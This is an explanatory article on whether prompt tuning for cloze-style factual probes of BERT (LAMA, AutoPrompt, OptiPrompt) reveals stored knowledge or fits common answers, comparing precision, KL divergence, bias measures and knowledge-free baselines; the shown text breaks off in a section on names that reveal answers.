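# Prompt tuning on factual-recall probes: stored knowledge or overfitting?

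## How cloze probes work and why a tuned prompt's gain is ambiguous

A factual-recall probe tests which facts a language model has stored by giving it a sentence with a missing word. For example, a researcher enters "Dante was born in [blank]" and marks the answer right if the model gives "Florence" the highest probability. This kind of fill-in-the-blank exercise is called a cloze test, and the sentence around the blank is the prompt. Researchers can use a set of example facts to choose the prompt's wording, a practice called prompt tuning, and the model then gets many more answers right without any change to the model itself. The extra right answers could be facts that the model had already stored but that a poorly worded prompt failed to retrieve. They could also be good guesses, because the example facts reveal which answers are common on the test.

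The experiments that opened this dispute date from 2019 to 2021, and most of them used BERT, a model Google released in 2018. BERT suits these experiments because it was trained on cloze tests. Its developers hid random words in English Wikipedia and a large collection of books, then adjusted the network's weights (the numbers that determine its output) until it could restore many of the hidden words from the text on both sides. BERT-base, the version behind most of the figures below, has 110 million weights, far fewer than the models of 2026.

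### LAMA and the lower-bound argument

*Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (Petroni et al., 2019) introduced the standard benchmark, LAMA (Language Model Analysis). It is built from fact triples, each with a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Dante, place of birth, Florence). Work on prompt tuning concentrates on the part of LAMA drawn from Wikidata, the structured database that accompanies Wikipedia. This part covers 41 relations, with at most 1,000 facts for each and 34,039 in all. For every relation, Petroni and colleagues wrote one cloze prompt by hand, with a slot for the subject and a blank for the object, and then filled the slot with each subject in turn.

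Two restrictions keep the scoring simple. The correct object, or gold answer, must be a single token, meaning one item of the model's vocabulary and usually a whole word. Longer answers would need a search procedure with settings of its own, and those settings would blur the measurement. The model's answer must also come from a list of about 21,000 tokens that all the models in the comparison shared. The score is precision at one, or P@1, the share of test facts for which the model's top answer is the gold object:

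$$\text{P@1}_r = \frac{\text{number of facts in } D_r \text{ with } \hat{o}=o}{|D_r|}, \qquad \text{P@1} = \text{mean of } \text{P@1}_r \text{ over the 41 relations}$$

$D_r$ is the set of test facts for relation $r$, $|D_r|$ is the number of facts in that set, $o$ is the gold object and $\hat{o}$ is the model's top answer. The measure averages within each relation first, so a relation with 225 facts counts as much as one with 996. On this measure, BERT-base scored 31.1% and BERT-large, which is about three times its size, scored 32.3%.

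Petroni and colleagues read such figures as a lower bound on what the models had stored, because they had tried only one sentence per relation in the benchmark and knew that other sentences did better for some relations. They argued by analogy with an ordinary database, which has a single identifier for each relation. A user who types "is-working-for" where the database has "works-for" gets nothing back, even though the fact is there. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from BERT. With the prompt "DirectX is developed by [blank]", BERT ranked Intel first and Microsoft second. With "[blank] released the DirectX", it ranked Microsoft first.

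This argument accounts only for scores that are too low because a bad prompt hid a fact. But the score is a lower bound only if right answers are also evidence of stored facts, and a lucky guess counts as much as a recalled fact. Petroni and colleagues calculated that always guessing the most common object for each relation would score 22.0%, not far below BERT's 31.1%. They also warned that BERT might have learned loose associations between names that occur together in text. A hand-written prompt limits this problem because its writer did not fit it to a list of answers, a safeguard that tuning removes.

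### Four ways of getting a prompt

The first way to make a prompt is to write it by hand. Jiang and colleagues tried to improve on handwritten prompts with a collection called LPAQA (LM Prompt And Query Archive), which they built by mining and paraphrasing. To mine prompts, they took pairs of names that stand in a given relation, found Wikipedia sentences containing both, and kept the words in between, so "Barack Obama was born in Hawaii" yields "[subject] was born in [blank]". When the words expressing the relation were not between the names, they used a grammatical parser to extract the phrase that links them, as in "capital of France is Paris". To paraphrase, they machine-translated existing prompts into German and back.

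Either method produces up to 40 candidate prompts per relation. To choose among them, Jiang and colleagues gathered a separate set of example facts from Wikidata, with no overlap with LAMA, scored every candidate on it and kept the best. They also combined several prompts with learned weights, which raised BERT-base's accuracy to 39.6%.

*AutoPrompt* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) searches for prompts that need not read as English. Each prompt consists of the subject, then five or seven "trigger" tokens, then the blank. The triggers start as placeholders. At each step, the program picks one trigger and uses a gradient to estimate how much each token in the vocabulary would raise the probability of the right answers in that position. It then runs the model on the most promising tokens and keeps the one that does best. The search uses up to 1,000 facts per relation, none of them in LAMA,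 with 80% for tuning and 20% for choosing among the results. To keep answers out of the prompt, the program excludes proper nouns and any gold object in the tuning facts from the triggers. The search therefore can't use "Paris" as a trigger, but it can still find a string of other tokens that happens to push BERT towards Paris.

The fourth method does without words altogether. Before BERT processes a token it looks up a vector, a list of 768 numbers that represents the token. AutoPrompt has to choose among the vectors of real tokens, whereas OptiPrompt, the method that Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, introduced, can put any 768 numbers in those positions. For each relation it looks for the vectors that minimise

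$$\mathcal{L}_r = -\frac{1}{|D_r^{\text{tune}}|}\sum_{(s,o)\in D_r^{\text{tune}}}\log P\big(\text{blank}=o \mid t_r(s)\big)$$

where $D_r^{\text{tune}}$ is the set of tuning facts and $t_r(s)$ is the prompt with subject $s$ in its slot. The loss is high when the model gives the gold objects low probability, and gradient descent shifts the vectors a little at a time to bring it down. Everything else stays frozen, including all of BERT's own weights and its vectors for ordinary words.

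So OptiPrompt cannot write new facts into the model. With five vectors, it adjusts 3,840 numbers per relation, and those numbers must hold everything it learns from its 800 tuning facts (another 200 are used for development). That is probably far too few to store a long list of people's birthplaces, but plenty to record which few answers are most common. The vectors can start at random or from the words of the hand-written prompt, and starting from the hand-written prompt gave the best scores.

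The table shows all four forms of the prompt for one relation, country of citizenship. The scores are the ones Zhong and colleagues reported for BERT-base.

| How the prompt came about | Prompt for country of citizenship | P@1 on this relation | P@1 over all 41 relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand (LAMA) | [subject] is [blank] citizen | 0.0 | 31.1 |
| Mined or paraphrased (LPAQA) | [subject] is a citizen of [blank] | 41.5 | 34.1 |
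| Searched word by word (AutoPrompt) | [subject] m³ badminton pieces internationally representing [blank] | 45.8 | 42.2 |
| Optimised as vectors (OptiPrompt) | [subject] v₁ [blank] v₂, with v₁ and v₂ starting as the vectors for "is" and "citizen" | 47.1 | 48.6 |

### Two readings of the same gain

The overall score rises by 17.5 points from the first row to the last, although the model is unchanged. Jiang and colleagues described their part of the rise as a tighter lower bound on what the model knows. Shin and colleagues concluded from theirs that BERT "contains more factual knowledge than previously estimated".

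The citizenship prompts show why that reading is natural. "[subject] is [blank] citizen" calls for an adjective, but the gold answers are names of countries, so the hand-written prompt scores zero, as it would even if BERT had stored every subject's citizenship. For Jens Evensen, whose gold answer is Norway, the hand-written prompt produced "Danish", the LPAQA prompt produced "Sweden", which is wrong but is a country, and the AutoPrompt string produced "Norway".

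The sceptical reading starts from the answers. For each relation, the gold answer distribution records how often each object is the correct one among the test facts:

$$\pi_r(o) = \frac{\text{number of test facts for } r \text{ with object } o}{|D_r|}$$

LAMA's answer distributions are lopsided. *Knowledgeable or Educated Guess?* (Cao, Lin and colleagues, 2021) reports that the most common answer covers 22.04% of a relation's facts on average, and the five most common cover 48.03%. Some relations are much more skewed: French is the answer to 60% of the questions about native language, and Antarctica to 72% of those about continents. On the continent relation, the hand-written prompt scored 25.4% and OptiPrompt scored 86.3%. A prompt that always produced "Antarctica" would have scored 72%, so stored facts aren't needed to explain most of the gain. Cao and colleagues interpreted gains from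 prompt searching in general the same way, partly because they found that prompts score higher when their built-in bias towards certain answers more closely matches the distribution of gold answers.

The gains also tend to occur where guessing a common answer is more likely to succeed. In two of the 41 relations, capital and capital of, each subject has a different answer, so no answer is common. On these, the hand-written prompts scored 68.0% and the best overall version of OptiPrompt scored 59.6%. On relations such as place of birth, where many subjects share an answer, the hand-written prompts scored 32.4% and OptiPrompt scored 54.1%. Zhong and colleagues offered another explanation for the drop on capitals, which is that perhaps very few prompts elicit these facts well and the search has trouble finding them. The pattern is only suggestive because the first group has just two relations.

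Jiang and colleagues also computed a stricter score that averages over distinct answers instead of facts, so that French counts no more than a language that appears once. Always guessing the most common answer earns 22.0% on the usual score but 2.2% on this one. Their best single prompt per relation raised BERT-base from 31.1% to 34.1% on the usual score, but on the stricter one it only matched the hand-written prompts, at 22.8%. Their weighted combination of prompts raised the stricter score from 22.8% to 26.6%, less than half its gain on the usual score. At least for this method, then, part of the improvement depended on common answers and part did not.

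Retraining the whole model leaves the same ambiguity. In *Prompt Tuning or Fine-Tuning*, Fichtel, Kalo and Balke (2021) updated all of BERT-base's weights on the tuning facts that Shin and colleagues had collected. The model reached 48.4%, about the same as OptiPrompt, which tunes only a few thousand numbers. About 50 facts per relation were enough to reach roughly 44%. Fichtel and colleagues suggested that the knowledge was already in the weights and that training only adapted the model to short factual sentences. That is plausible, since 50 birthplaces can hardly teach a model the birthplaces of hundreds of other people. But 50 examples are also enough for a model to learn that one answer, such as Antarctica, is usually correct for a given relation.

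These experiments did not settle the disagreement. *Give Me the Facts!*, a survey by Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023), still called it unclear whether tuned prompts do better because they leak new knowledge into the model. Both explanations can be true, because the same prompt can repair the grammar for one subject and lead to a lucky guess for another. The useful question is how much each contributes to a given gain.

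### Why a held-out split does not settle it

The usual check for overfitting is to test a model on new examples, because a model that has fitted the quirks of its training examples does well on those and badly on new ones. The tuning studies followed this practice and kept every LAMA fact out of their tuning sets. They assumed that learning Dante was born in Florence should tell you nothing about where John Donne was born, an assumption Zhong and colleagues spelled out in order to reject. It holds for a single pair of facts but fails for a thousand facts of the same relation, because together they show which answers are common.

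Suppose a prompt makes the model answer $a$ whatever the subject is. Its expected score on any batch of facts with the answer distribution $\pi_r$ is $\pi_r(a)$. If $a$ is Antarctica, that is about 72% on the tuning, development and test facts alike. Because there is no gap between these scores, the prompt generalises perfectly by the textbook criterion, even though the model has not retrieved a fact about any place.

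Overfitting to the probe here means raising the score by using regularities that the tuning and test facts share, without retrieving the particular fact. The simplest such regularity is how often each answer occurs. Another is the link between names and answers. For example, a prompt that makes the model copy the first word of "BMW E9" into the blank gets the manufacturer right, and this works just as well on cars that were missing from the tuning set.

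Testing on held-out facts does little to separate stored knowledge from overfitting, as AutoPrompt's results show. Shin and colleagues noticed that their tuning facts had a slightly different distribution from LAMA's, so they ran a second evaluation on their own pool of facts, using 60% for tuning, 20% for development and 20% for testing. The five-token prompts scored 45.4% on the held-out facts, up from 42.9% on LAMA, while the hand-written prompts fell from 31.1% to 26.4%. AutoPrompt's advantage thus grew from 11.8 points to 19.0 when the test facts came from the same pool as the tuning facts. The lack of a drop on unseen facts is reassuring, but a wider advantage is also what one would expect if the prompts had fitted the pool's most common answers. Alternatively, the pool may contain more facts that suit the hand-written sentences badly. Shin and colleagues conceded that with imbalanced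 data their prompts often just make the majority answer more likely.

In practice, the tuning and test facts do not match exactly. Jiang and colleagues' tuning set has about 355 distinct objects per relation, compared with 151 in LAMA, so a little of this overfitting might still show up as a gap. Exposing the rest requires breaking the regularities that a random split preserves. Researchers have done this by using test sets in which every answer is correct equally often, and by tuning prompts on networks with random weights, which hold no facts but still produce some right answers.

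### Comparing scores across papers

The hand-written LAMA prompts are a fixed set of sentences, but their reported score varies from paper to paper. Petroni and colleagues got 31.1% with BERT-base, while Cao and colleagues got 30.4% with BERT-large. *Towards Alleviating the Object Bias in Prompt Tuning-based Factual Knowledge Extraction* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reported 29.6% with BERT-base on a version of the benchmark with 29,500 facts. AutoPrompt's published prompts also scored differently, with 42.9% in the original paper and 42.2% when Zhong and colleagues reran them, which they attributed to the list of permitted answers.

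The largest departure is the 37.1% that Xu, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Take Care of Your Prompt Bias!*, reported for the same sentences on BERT-base. They used typed scoring, which picks the model's answer only from candidates of the right kind, such as cities for a birthplace. This helps hand-written prompts more than tuned ones:

| Prompts | P@1 over a shared vocabulary (Zhong and colleagues) | Gain over hand-written | P@1 with typed scoring (Xu and colleagues) | Gain over hand-written |
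|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 31.1 | – | 37.1 | – |
| LPAQA | 34.1 | 3.0 | 38.1 | 1.0 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 11.1 | 43.9 | 6.8 |
| OptiPrompt | 48.6 | 17.5 | 49.4 | 12.3 |

The comparison is rough because Xu and colleagues had to train their own OptiPrompt vectors, but all three gains shrink by two to five points. This is probably because tuning adds information to the prompt about what kind of word belongs in the blank, and typed scoring supplies the same information for every prompt. Knowing that a city must follow "was born in" is not a stored fact about Dante, and it does not depend on which cities are common in the benchmark, so this part of the gain fits neither reading very well.

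A gain is meaningful only when both scores come from the same set-up. Subtracting Cao and colleagues' 30.4% from the 49.4% that Xu and colleagues measured for OptiPrompt would give a 19-point improvement that no experiment has produced.

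## Comparing precision with KL divergence to the gold answers

One way to test whether a prompt favours the benchmark's common answers is to remove the subject and see what the model predicts. If the sentence does not mention Dante, the model cannot retrieve a fact about Dante, so its prediction must come from the prompt's wording and from general expectations it picked up in training. Cao and colleagues used KL divergence to measure how far such predictions lie from the gold answer distribution. They base their view that prompt searching raises scores by matching the benchmark's answers on this measurement. Their figures show a closer fit, but this does not rule out better retrieval.

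### The prompt-only query

Cao and colleagues took an ordinary cloze prompt, such as "Steve Jobs was born in [blank]", and replaced the subject with BERT's mask token, the placeholder for a missing word. This gives "[blank] was born in [blank]". They ran the model on this sentence and read its probabilities for the object's blank, here the second one. These probabilities form the prompt-only distribution, written $q_r(o)$ for relation $r$ and answer $o$. Computing it takes one run of the model per prompt, whereas measuring precision takes a run for every test fact.

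The prompt-only distribution shows a prompt's bias toward certain answers regardless of the subject. Hand-written prompts can have this bias too. When Xu and colleagues gave BERT-base a prompt-only query with "[subject] is affiliated with the [blank] religion", the model assigned "Christian" a probability of about 90%.

A prompt's bias toward certain answers when it has no subject would matter little if a real subject overrode it. To check, Cao and colleagues put the subjects back and compared the distribution of BERT-large's answers with the prompt-only distribution. They used their own test set, in which every answer to a relation is correct equally often, so an uneven distribution of answers could not simply reflect uneven facts. The Pearson correlation between the two distributions was above 0.6 in more than half of the relations for hand-written, mined and AutoPrompt prompts alike. They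 described the model's behaviour as "guided guessing", in which the prompt supplies a set of likely answers and the subject has a moderate influence on the choice. Where the correlation was low, they found the main reason was that the subject had indicated what kind of word to expect.

### Turning the mismatch into a number

KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler divergence) expresses the distance between two distributions as a single number. With the gold answer distribution $\pi_r$ in front, the formula is

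$$D(\pi_r\,\|\,q_r)=\sum_{o:\,\pi_r(o)>0}\pi_r(o)\,\ln\frac{\pi_r(o)}{q_r(o)}$$

KL divergence divides each gold answer's share of the test facts by its prompt-only probability, takes the logarithm, and averages the results, weighting each by the answer's share. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows when the prompt gives common answers too little probability. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and each extra nat means the gold answers are, on average, another 2.7 times less probable under the prompt than their shares.

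Probabilities close to zero have a large effect on this sum. The hand-written citizenship prompt, "[subject] is [blank] citizen", has a reported divergence of 24.67. If that figure is $D(\pi_r\|q_r)$ in nats, the model gave the typical country about $2\times10^{-11}$ times its gold share. Lowering a country's probability from $10^{-6}$ to $10^{-12}$ greatly increases the divergence but doesn't change precision, because neither probability is enough to make that country the top answer. A program that rounded every probability below $10^{-6}$ up to $10^{-6}$ could never return a divergence above 13.8.

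KL divergence also depends on the order of the two distributions. $D(q_r\|\pi_r)$ sums over every word to which the model gives nonzero probability, and most of those words are never a correct answer. Their gold share is zero, so the divergence is infinite unless the program replaces the zeros with a small positive number, a step known as smoothing. The size of that number then largely determines the result. If a prompt gives 90% of its probability to one word that is never correct, that word alone adds 24.8 nats when the number is $10^{-12}$ and 12.3 nats when it is $10^{-6}$.

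Cao and colleagues' paper does not state the direction of the KL divergence, the base of the logarithm or the smoothing, and a value of 24.67 is possible in either direction. The order of prompts within their table is still informative, since the same calculation presumably produced every row. A value computed with other code is not comparable with theirs. Their released code has a command for this calculation, and running a new prompt through it would avoid the problem.

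### The results on BERT-large

The averages run in the order that the overfitting explanation predicts:

| Prompts | P@1 on LAMA | KL divergence between prompt-only and gold answer distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | 30.36 | 12.27 |
| Mined (LPAQA) | 39.49 | 10.40 |
| Searched (AutoPrompt) | 40.36 | 10.27 |

Three averages are weak evidence for Cao and colleagues' claim that KL divergence is a strong indicator of a prompt's performance. Even if the two measures were unrelated, three pairs of numbers would fall into perfect reverse order one time in six, and the last two rows hardly differ on either measure. The comparison also leaves out prompts optimised as vectors, which score highest on LAMA.

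They also gave three examples of relations on which a mined prompt did much better than the hand-written one:

| Relation | Prompt | Origin | P@1 | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizenship | [subject] is [blank] citizen | Hand-written | 0.00 | 24.67 |
| Citizenship | [subject] returned to [blank] | Mined | 43.58 | 6.32 |
| Work location | [subject] used to work in [blank] | Hand-written | 11.01 | 19.07 |
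| Work location | [subject] was born in [blank] | Mined | 40.25 | 2.21 |
| Instance of | [subject] is a [blank] | Hand-written | 30.15 | 22.98 |
| Instance of | [subject] is a small [blank] | Mined | 52.60 | 13.98 |

Within each relation, the prompt with the lower divergence has higher precision, but this does not hold across relations. "[subject] is a small [blank]" has the highest precision in the table and a divergence of 13.98, while the prompt with the lowest divergence, 2.21, has a precision of 40.25%. Precision and divergence depend on how many answers a relation has, how skewed their distribution is and how hard the facts are, so divergence is only useful for comparing prompts for the same relation.

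The three examples also account for a large share of the average fall in divergence. Moving from hand-written to mined prompts lowers the divergence by 18.35, 16.86 and 9.00 on these relations. If the averages are plain means over 41 relations and use these same prompts, the three relations contribute 1.08 points of the 1.87-point fall. On the other 38, the divergence would then fall by only about 0.85 on average, while precision would still rise by about 7.3 points. Some of those 38 may have large drops that are offset by rises in others, which only a relation-by-relation plot would show. But the averages alone do not show that most of the precision gain came with a much closer fit.

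### An invented example

A small example shows what the comparison can detect. Suppose a test of native languages has four possible answers: French is correct for 50% of the people, English for 30%, German for 10% and Italian for 10%. The model recalls 20% of the facts, spread evenly over the four answers' subjects. For everybody else it gives the prompt's favourite answer, the one with the highest prompt-only probability. Its expected score is then

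$$\text{P@1}=k+(1-k)\,\pi_r(a)$$

where $k$ is the share of facts it recalls and $a$ is the favourite answer. A prompt with no favourite makes it choose at random, which succeeds a quarter of the time.

| Prompt | Prompt-only probabilities (French, English, German, Italian) | $D(\pi_r\|q_r)$ in nats | P@1 on the skewed test | P@1 if all four answers were equally common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.218 | 40% | 40% |
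| B | 0.55, 0.25, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.007 | 60% | 40% |
| C | 0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 1.150 | 60% | 40% |
| D | 0.39, 0.41, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.031 | 44% | 40% |

Both prompts score 20% from recall. Prompt A gains another 20% from random guesses, while Prompt B gains another 40% by answering "French" for everybody else. The extra 20 points come entirely from overfitting to the probe, and the fall in divergence from 0.218 to 0.007 correctly indicates this. When the answers are balanced, "French" is right only a quarter of the time, and Prompt B loses its advantage.

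The comparison can also identify a gain that comes from better recall. Suppose prompt A is reworded so that the model recalls 50% of the facts and the prompt-only distribution stays uniform. Precision rises to 62.5%, slightly above prompt B's, and the divergence does not change. A large gain in precision with no fall in divergence is therefore hard to attribute to fitting the answer distribution.

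The diagnostic fails for prompts C and D, which show that a prompt can overfit badly with a high divergence and gain little with a very low one. P@1 depends only on the top-ranked answer, while KL divergence depends on the whole distribution. Prompt C puts nearly all the probability on French and far too little on English, German and Italian, so its divergence is five times that of prompt A, yet it still gains the full 20 points from guessing. Prompt D matches the distribution of gold answers almost perfectly, but it ranks English slightly above French and gains only four points.

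The same example helps interpret the correlation of 0.6. With balanced answers, prompt B makes the model answer "French" 85% of the time and each other language 5% of the time. The correlation between those shares and the prompt-only probabilities is 0.94. If the model recalled 80% of the facts instead of 20%, the shares would be 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%, but the correlation would still be 0.94, because Pearson correlation depends on the pattern of the differences and not their size. So the result from Cao and colleagues shows that the prompt still influences the predictions when the subject is present. It doesn't show how many answers were guesses, and a correlation alone can't support their statement that the prompt "dominates" the predictions.

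### When a low divergence does not mean overfitting

The hand-written citizenship prompt failed because its grammar calls for an adjective instead of a country. Any rewording that makes the model name a country will raise the probability of all the gold answers, so the divergence will fall even if the prompt contains no information about which countries are common.

The formula splits neatly into these two effects. Let $m_r$ be the total prompt-only probability of all the relation's gold answers, and let $\tilde q_r(o)=q_r(o)/m_r$ be the distribution among those answers alone. Then

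$$D(\pi_r\,\|\,q_r)=-\ln m_r+D(\pi_r\,\|\,\tilde q_r)$$

The term $-\ln m_r$ measures how much probability goes to words that are never correct, which depends mostly on grammar and word type. The term $D(\pi_r\|\tilde q_r)$ measures how badly the prompt fits the relative frequencies of the answers, and this is the term that bears on overfitting to common answers. In the language example, a prompt that gave 1% of its probability to the four languages, evenly, and 99% to other words would have a divergence of 4.82 nats. A rewording that put all of the probability on the languages, still evenly, would reduce the divergence to 0.218 nats. That is a much bigger fall than from prompt A to prompt B, even though the new prompt favours no language over another. The score could rise from zero to 40%, and half of that would be recalled facts.

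For citizenship, the divergence fell by 18.35. For a relation with LAMA's average of 151 distinct answers, a prompt that spread its probability evenly over those answers would have a divergence of at most $\ln 151$, about 5.0 nats. Most of the 18.35 drop therefore probably comes from getting the model to name countries at all. The same reasoning applies to either direction of the KL divergence, because probability on words that are never correct also inflates $D(q_r\|\pi_r)$.

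A different experiment by Cao and colleagues supports this reading. They kept the hand-written prompts and put ten completed examples before each query, such as "Obama was born in Hawaii" before the question about Steve Jobs. None of the ten had the query's gold answer as its object, so copying from the examples could not produce a correct answer. They also checked whether each answer was of the right type, which they defined as the narrowest Wikidata category that covers more than 80% of a relation's gold answers. For citizenship, this is "sovereign state".

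With the wording still "is [blank] citizen", the examples raised precision on citizenship by 43.37 points, almost exactly what "[subject] returned to [blank]" achieved without examples. The share of answers that were sovereign states rose by 84.16 points, and every answer that went from wrong to right had also changed type. The LPAQA prompt that plainly states citizenship did about as well on the smaller BERT-base, at 41.5%. Any prompt that gets the model to name a country can therefore achieve nearly the whole gain. The model may then pick the right country because it has stored the fact, or it may infer a likely country from the person's name. The Danish and Swedish near misses for Jens Evensen suggest that his name at least pointed BERT-base to Scandinavia.

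Across all relations, the examples raised BERT-large's precision from 30.36% to 36.23%, but they did little to help it choose among words of the right type. The correct answer's rank within its type improved for 33.05% of queries and worsened for 31.47%, close to what random shuffling would produce. Making the type clear added 5.87 points, compared with the 9.13 points that mined prompts gained over hand-written ones, so a gain of this size can occur without any better fit to the frequencies of particular answers. The examples lowered precision on some relations, however, including place of birth. The two changes may therefore help with different facts, and we can't conclude that word type explains 5.87 of the 9.13 points.

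The "instance of" relation is much better evidence for the overfitting explanation. Adding examples raised precision by only 2.06 points and the share of answers of the correct type by 4.34 points, so the hand-written prompt did not often produce the wrong kind of word. However, the category was "concrete object", which is so broad that the check could easily miss finer differences. Adding the word "small" raised precision by 22.45 points and lowered the divergence by 9.00, even though the word gives no information about what any particular subject is. It presumably makes a few common answers that people often describe as small more probable, and others less so.

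A model that closely matches the answer frequencies may still have stored knowledge. Consider a model that had learned every birthplace in Wikipedia. Given "[blank] was born in [blank]", with no person named, its best prediction would be the frequency with which each place occurs as a birthplace. BERT's training favors this prediction because, when the surrounding text does not determine a hidden word, the loss is lowest if the model's probabilities match how often each word occurs there. LAMA's Wikidata facts also correspond to statements in Wikipedia, so the two sets of frequencies should be fairly similar. The well-informed model would then have low divergence and high precision, just like a model that only guesses common answers. The two models differ when the subject is present, because the well-informed model no longer predicts the common answer for people born elsewhere.

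Prompt selection makes the correlation between precision and KL divergence harder to interpret. Mining and AutoPrompt both choose prompts that give right answers on example facts. Correct grammar, better retrieval and a better fit to common answers all help a prompt do this. The chosen prompts will tend to have all three, and their divergence will be lower whichever one raised precision most.

A stricter test would compare many prompts for one relation. LPAQA's pool of candidates is large enough to find prompts that give similar amounts of probability to the right kind of word but differ in how well they fit the answer frequencies. If precision still rose among these prompts as $D(\pi_r\|\tilde q_r)$ fell, word type could not explain the link. If precision varied widely among prompts with nearly the same divergence, the cause would have to be something other than fit to the answers, possibly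 better retrieval. We cannot separate these cases with only three averages and three hand-picked examples.

### Measures that need no gold answers

KL divergence from the gold answers depends on the benchmark. Two alternatives describe the prompt-only distribution by itself, by measuring how far it is from uniform, meaning equal probability for every candidate answer. Xu and colleagues used Jensen–Shannon divergence:

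$$\text{JS}(q_r,u_r)=\tfrac12 D(q_r\,\|\,v_r)+\tfrac12 D(u_r\,\|\,v_r),\qquad v_r=\tfrac12(q_r+u_r)$$

Here $u_r$ is the uniform distribution and $v_r$ is the average of the two. They preferred this measure because it gives the same value in both directions and cannot become infinite. It needs no smoothing, because $v_r$ is above zero wherever either distribution is. Its maximum is $\ln 2$, about 0.69, with natural logarithms. They also counted only candidates of the right type, which removes most of the grammar problem that inflates the KL figures.

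On the BERT models, the hand-written and LPAQA prompts had similar values, AutoPrompt's were higher, and OptiPrompt's were the highest, at up to 0.6. This fits the suspicion that tuning adds bias. But BERT-large also showed more bias than BERT-base on the same hand-written prompts, so the value depends on the model as well as the prompt. On RoBERTa-large, which has BERT's basic design but was trained for longer, bias barely differed between the four kinds of prompt (0.55 to 0.58), although precision on LAMA ranged from 36.4% for the hand-written prompts to 48.5% for OptiPrompt.

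Zhao, Yoshinaga and Oba (2024), in *What Matters in Memorizing and Recalling Facts?*, used entropy, which is highest when all candidates are equally likely and zero when one has all the probability:

$$\text{bias level}=1-\frac{H(q_r)}{H_{\max}},\qquad H(q_r)=-\sum_{o}q_r(o)\ln q_r(o)$$

$H_{\max}$ is the entropy of the uniform distribution, $\ln n$ for $n$ candidates. The bias level equals $D(q_r\|u_r)/\ln n$, where $D(q_r\|u_r)$ is the KL divergence from uniform. Dividing by $\ln n$ makes the bias level range from 0 to 1 regardless of how many candidates a relation has.

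Neither measure depends on which answers the prompt favours. Prompt B from the language example has a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.062 and a bias level of 0.18. Reversing its probabilities, so that Italian gets 0.55 and French gets 0.10, leaves both values unchanged but lowers the score from 60% to 28%, because the favoured answer is now right for only 10% of the people. $D(\pi_r\|q_r)$, however, rises from 0.007 to 0.872. On RoBERTa-large, tuning may have made the opposite change, redirecting an equally strong bias toward answers that are more common in LAMA.

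Xu and colleagues treat a uniform prompt-only distribution as the ideal, which is debatable because a well-informed model should assign more probability to common birthplaces than to rare ones. Distance from uniform is a reasonable measure of how strongly a prompt favors some answers over others, but a strong preference does not necessarily make the prompt bad.

The result may also depend on what replaces the subject. A mask token can lead BERT to make predictions as if a suitable subject were there, and Xu and colleagues acknowledged that it may not be the best choice. Xu and colleagues used "N/A" for Llama 2, which has no mask token. Zhao and colleagues averaged the distributions from three meaningless subjects, "N/A", a question mark and an empty string, which makes the estimate less dependent on any one of them.

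Their benchmark, MyriadLAMA, has 100 prompts for each of LAMA's 41 relations. They wrote five by hand and had GPT-4 paraphrase each one 19 times. For the relation "instance of", the answer "science" has a prompt-only probability of 8.30% on average over all the prompts, but 52.79% for the prompt "[blank] contains [subject] as one of its elements". Nobody had tuned that prompt on example facts, so a strong bias can come from wording alone.

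Zhao and colleagues proposed evaluating models with many prompts to dilute such quirks. They measured the bias of a set of prompts by averaging the prompts' distributions and then computing the entropy. Averaging cannot raise the bias above the average for the individual prompts, because the entropy of an average is never less than the average of the entropies. The bias always falls when the distributions differ, so only the size of the reduction is informative. If all 100 prompts leaned toward the same common answer, most of the bias would remain after averaging.

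## Measuring what can be scored without stored facts

Bias measures show which answers a prompt favours, but not how many test facts that preference gets right. Zhong and colleagues estimated that number by running LAMA on systems with no usable knowledge of the test subjects. Two are simple classifiers with no language model. The others are copies of BERT in which random numbers replace some or all of the trained weights. Any correct answers from these systems come from regularities in the tuning facts or from luck.

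### Baselines fitted to the tuning facts

For each relation, the simplest baseline always answers with the most common object in the tuning facts, and it scores 17.3% on LAMA. Petroni and colleagues got 22.0% with the same strategy because they took the most common object from the test facts, which no tuning method sees. So 17.3% is the better estimate of what a prompt could score by learning one answer per relation.

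The second baseline is a Naive Bayes classifier, an old method for sorting texts by the words in them. Here the text is just the subject's name, and the classifier picks the object

$$\hat o=\arg\max_o\; P(o\mid r)\prod_{i=1}^{|s|}P(w_i\mid o),\qquad P(w_i\mid o)=\frac{\text{count}(o,w_i)+1}{\sum_{w\in\mathcal V}\big(\text{count}(o,w)+1\big)}$$

$P(o\mid r)$ is the share of the relation's tuning facts that have object $o$, and $w_1,\dots,w_{|s|}$ are the tokens of the subject's name. $\text{count}(o,w)$ is how often token $w$ occurs in the names of tuning subjects with object $o$, and $\mathcal V$ is the vocabulary. The added ones keep a single unfamiliar word from reducing the whole product to zero. (Zhong and colleagues label the second factor as the probability of the object given the word, but their counts give the probability of the word given the object, which is the usual form.)

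The classifier can correctly predict who makes the "Chevrolet Impala" even if the tuning facts never mention the Impala. Suppose that Honda makes 90 of the products in the tuning set and Chevrolet makes 30. Suppose also that "Chevrolet" occurs 25 times in the names of Chevrolet's products and never in the names of Honda's, and that "Impala" does not occur at all. The denominators are nearly equal because each of the roughly 29,000 tokens in BERT's vocabulary adds one to both, so we can ignore them. Chevrolet then scores 30 × 26 × 1 = 780 and Honda scores 90 × 1 × 1 = 90, so the classifier predicts Chevrolet.

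On the real data, Naive Bayes scores 24.6% overall and 62.0% on manufacturers, where always predicting the most common manufacturer scores 8.9%. It also learns that a subject with "football" in its name probably belongs to FIFA. On the two capital relations, where subjects don't share answers, it scores 0.3%.

These scores measure how well the test answers can be predicted from the tuning facts alone. BERT may also have stored many of the facts that can be predicted this way, and a tuned prompt may not capture the patterns that make them predictable, so we can't simply deduct 24.6 points from a prompt's score.

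### Names that reveal the answer

BERT can also use clues in names without seeing any of the facts used for tuning, because its training text mentions many Italians with Italian names. *E-BERT* (Poerner, Waltinger and Schütze, 2019) illustrates this with French-speaking actors. When asked for each actor's native language, BERT-base answered French for Jean Marais, but Italian for Daniel Ceccaldi and Spanish for Sylvia Lopez.

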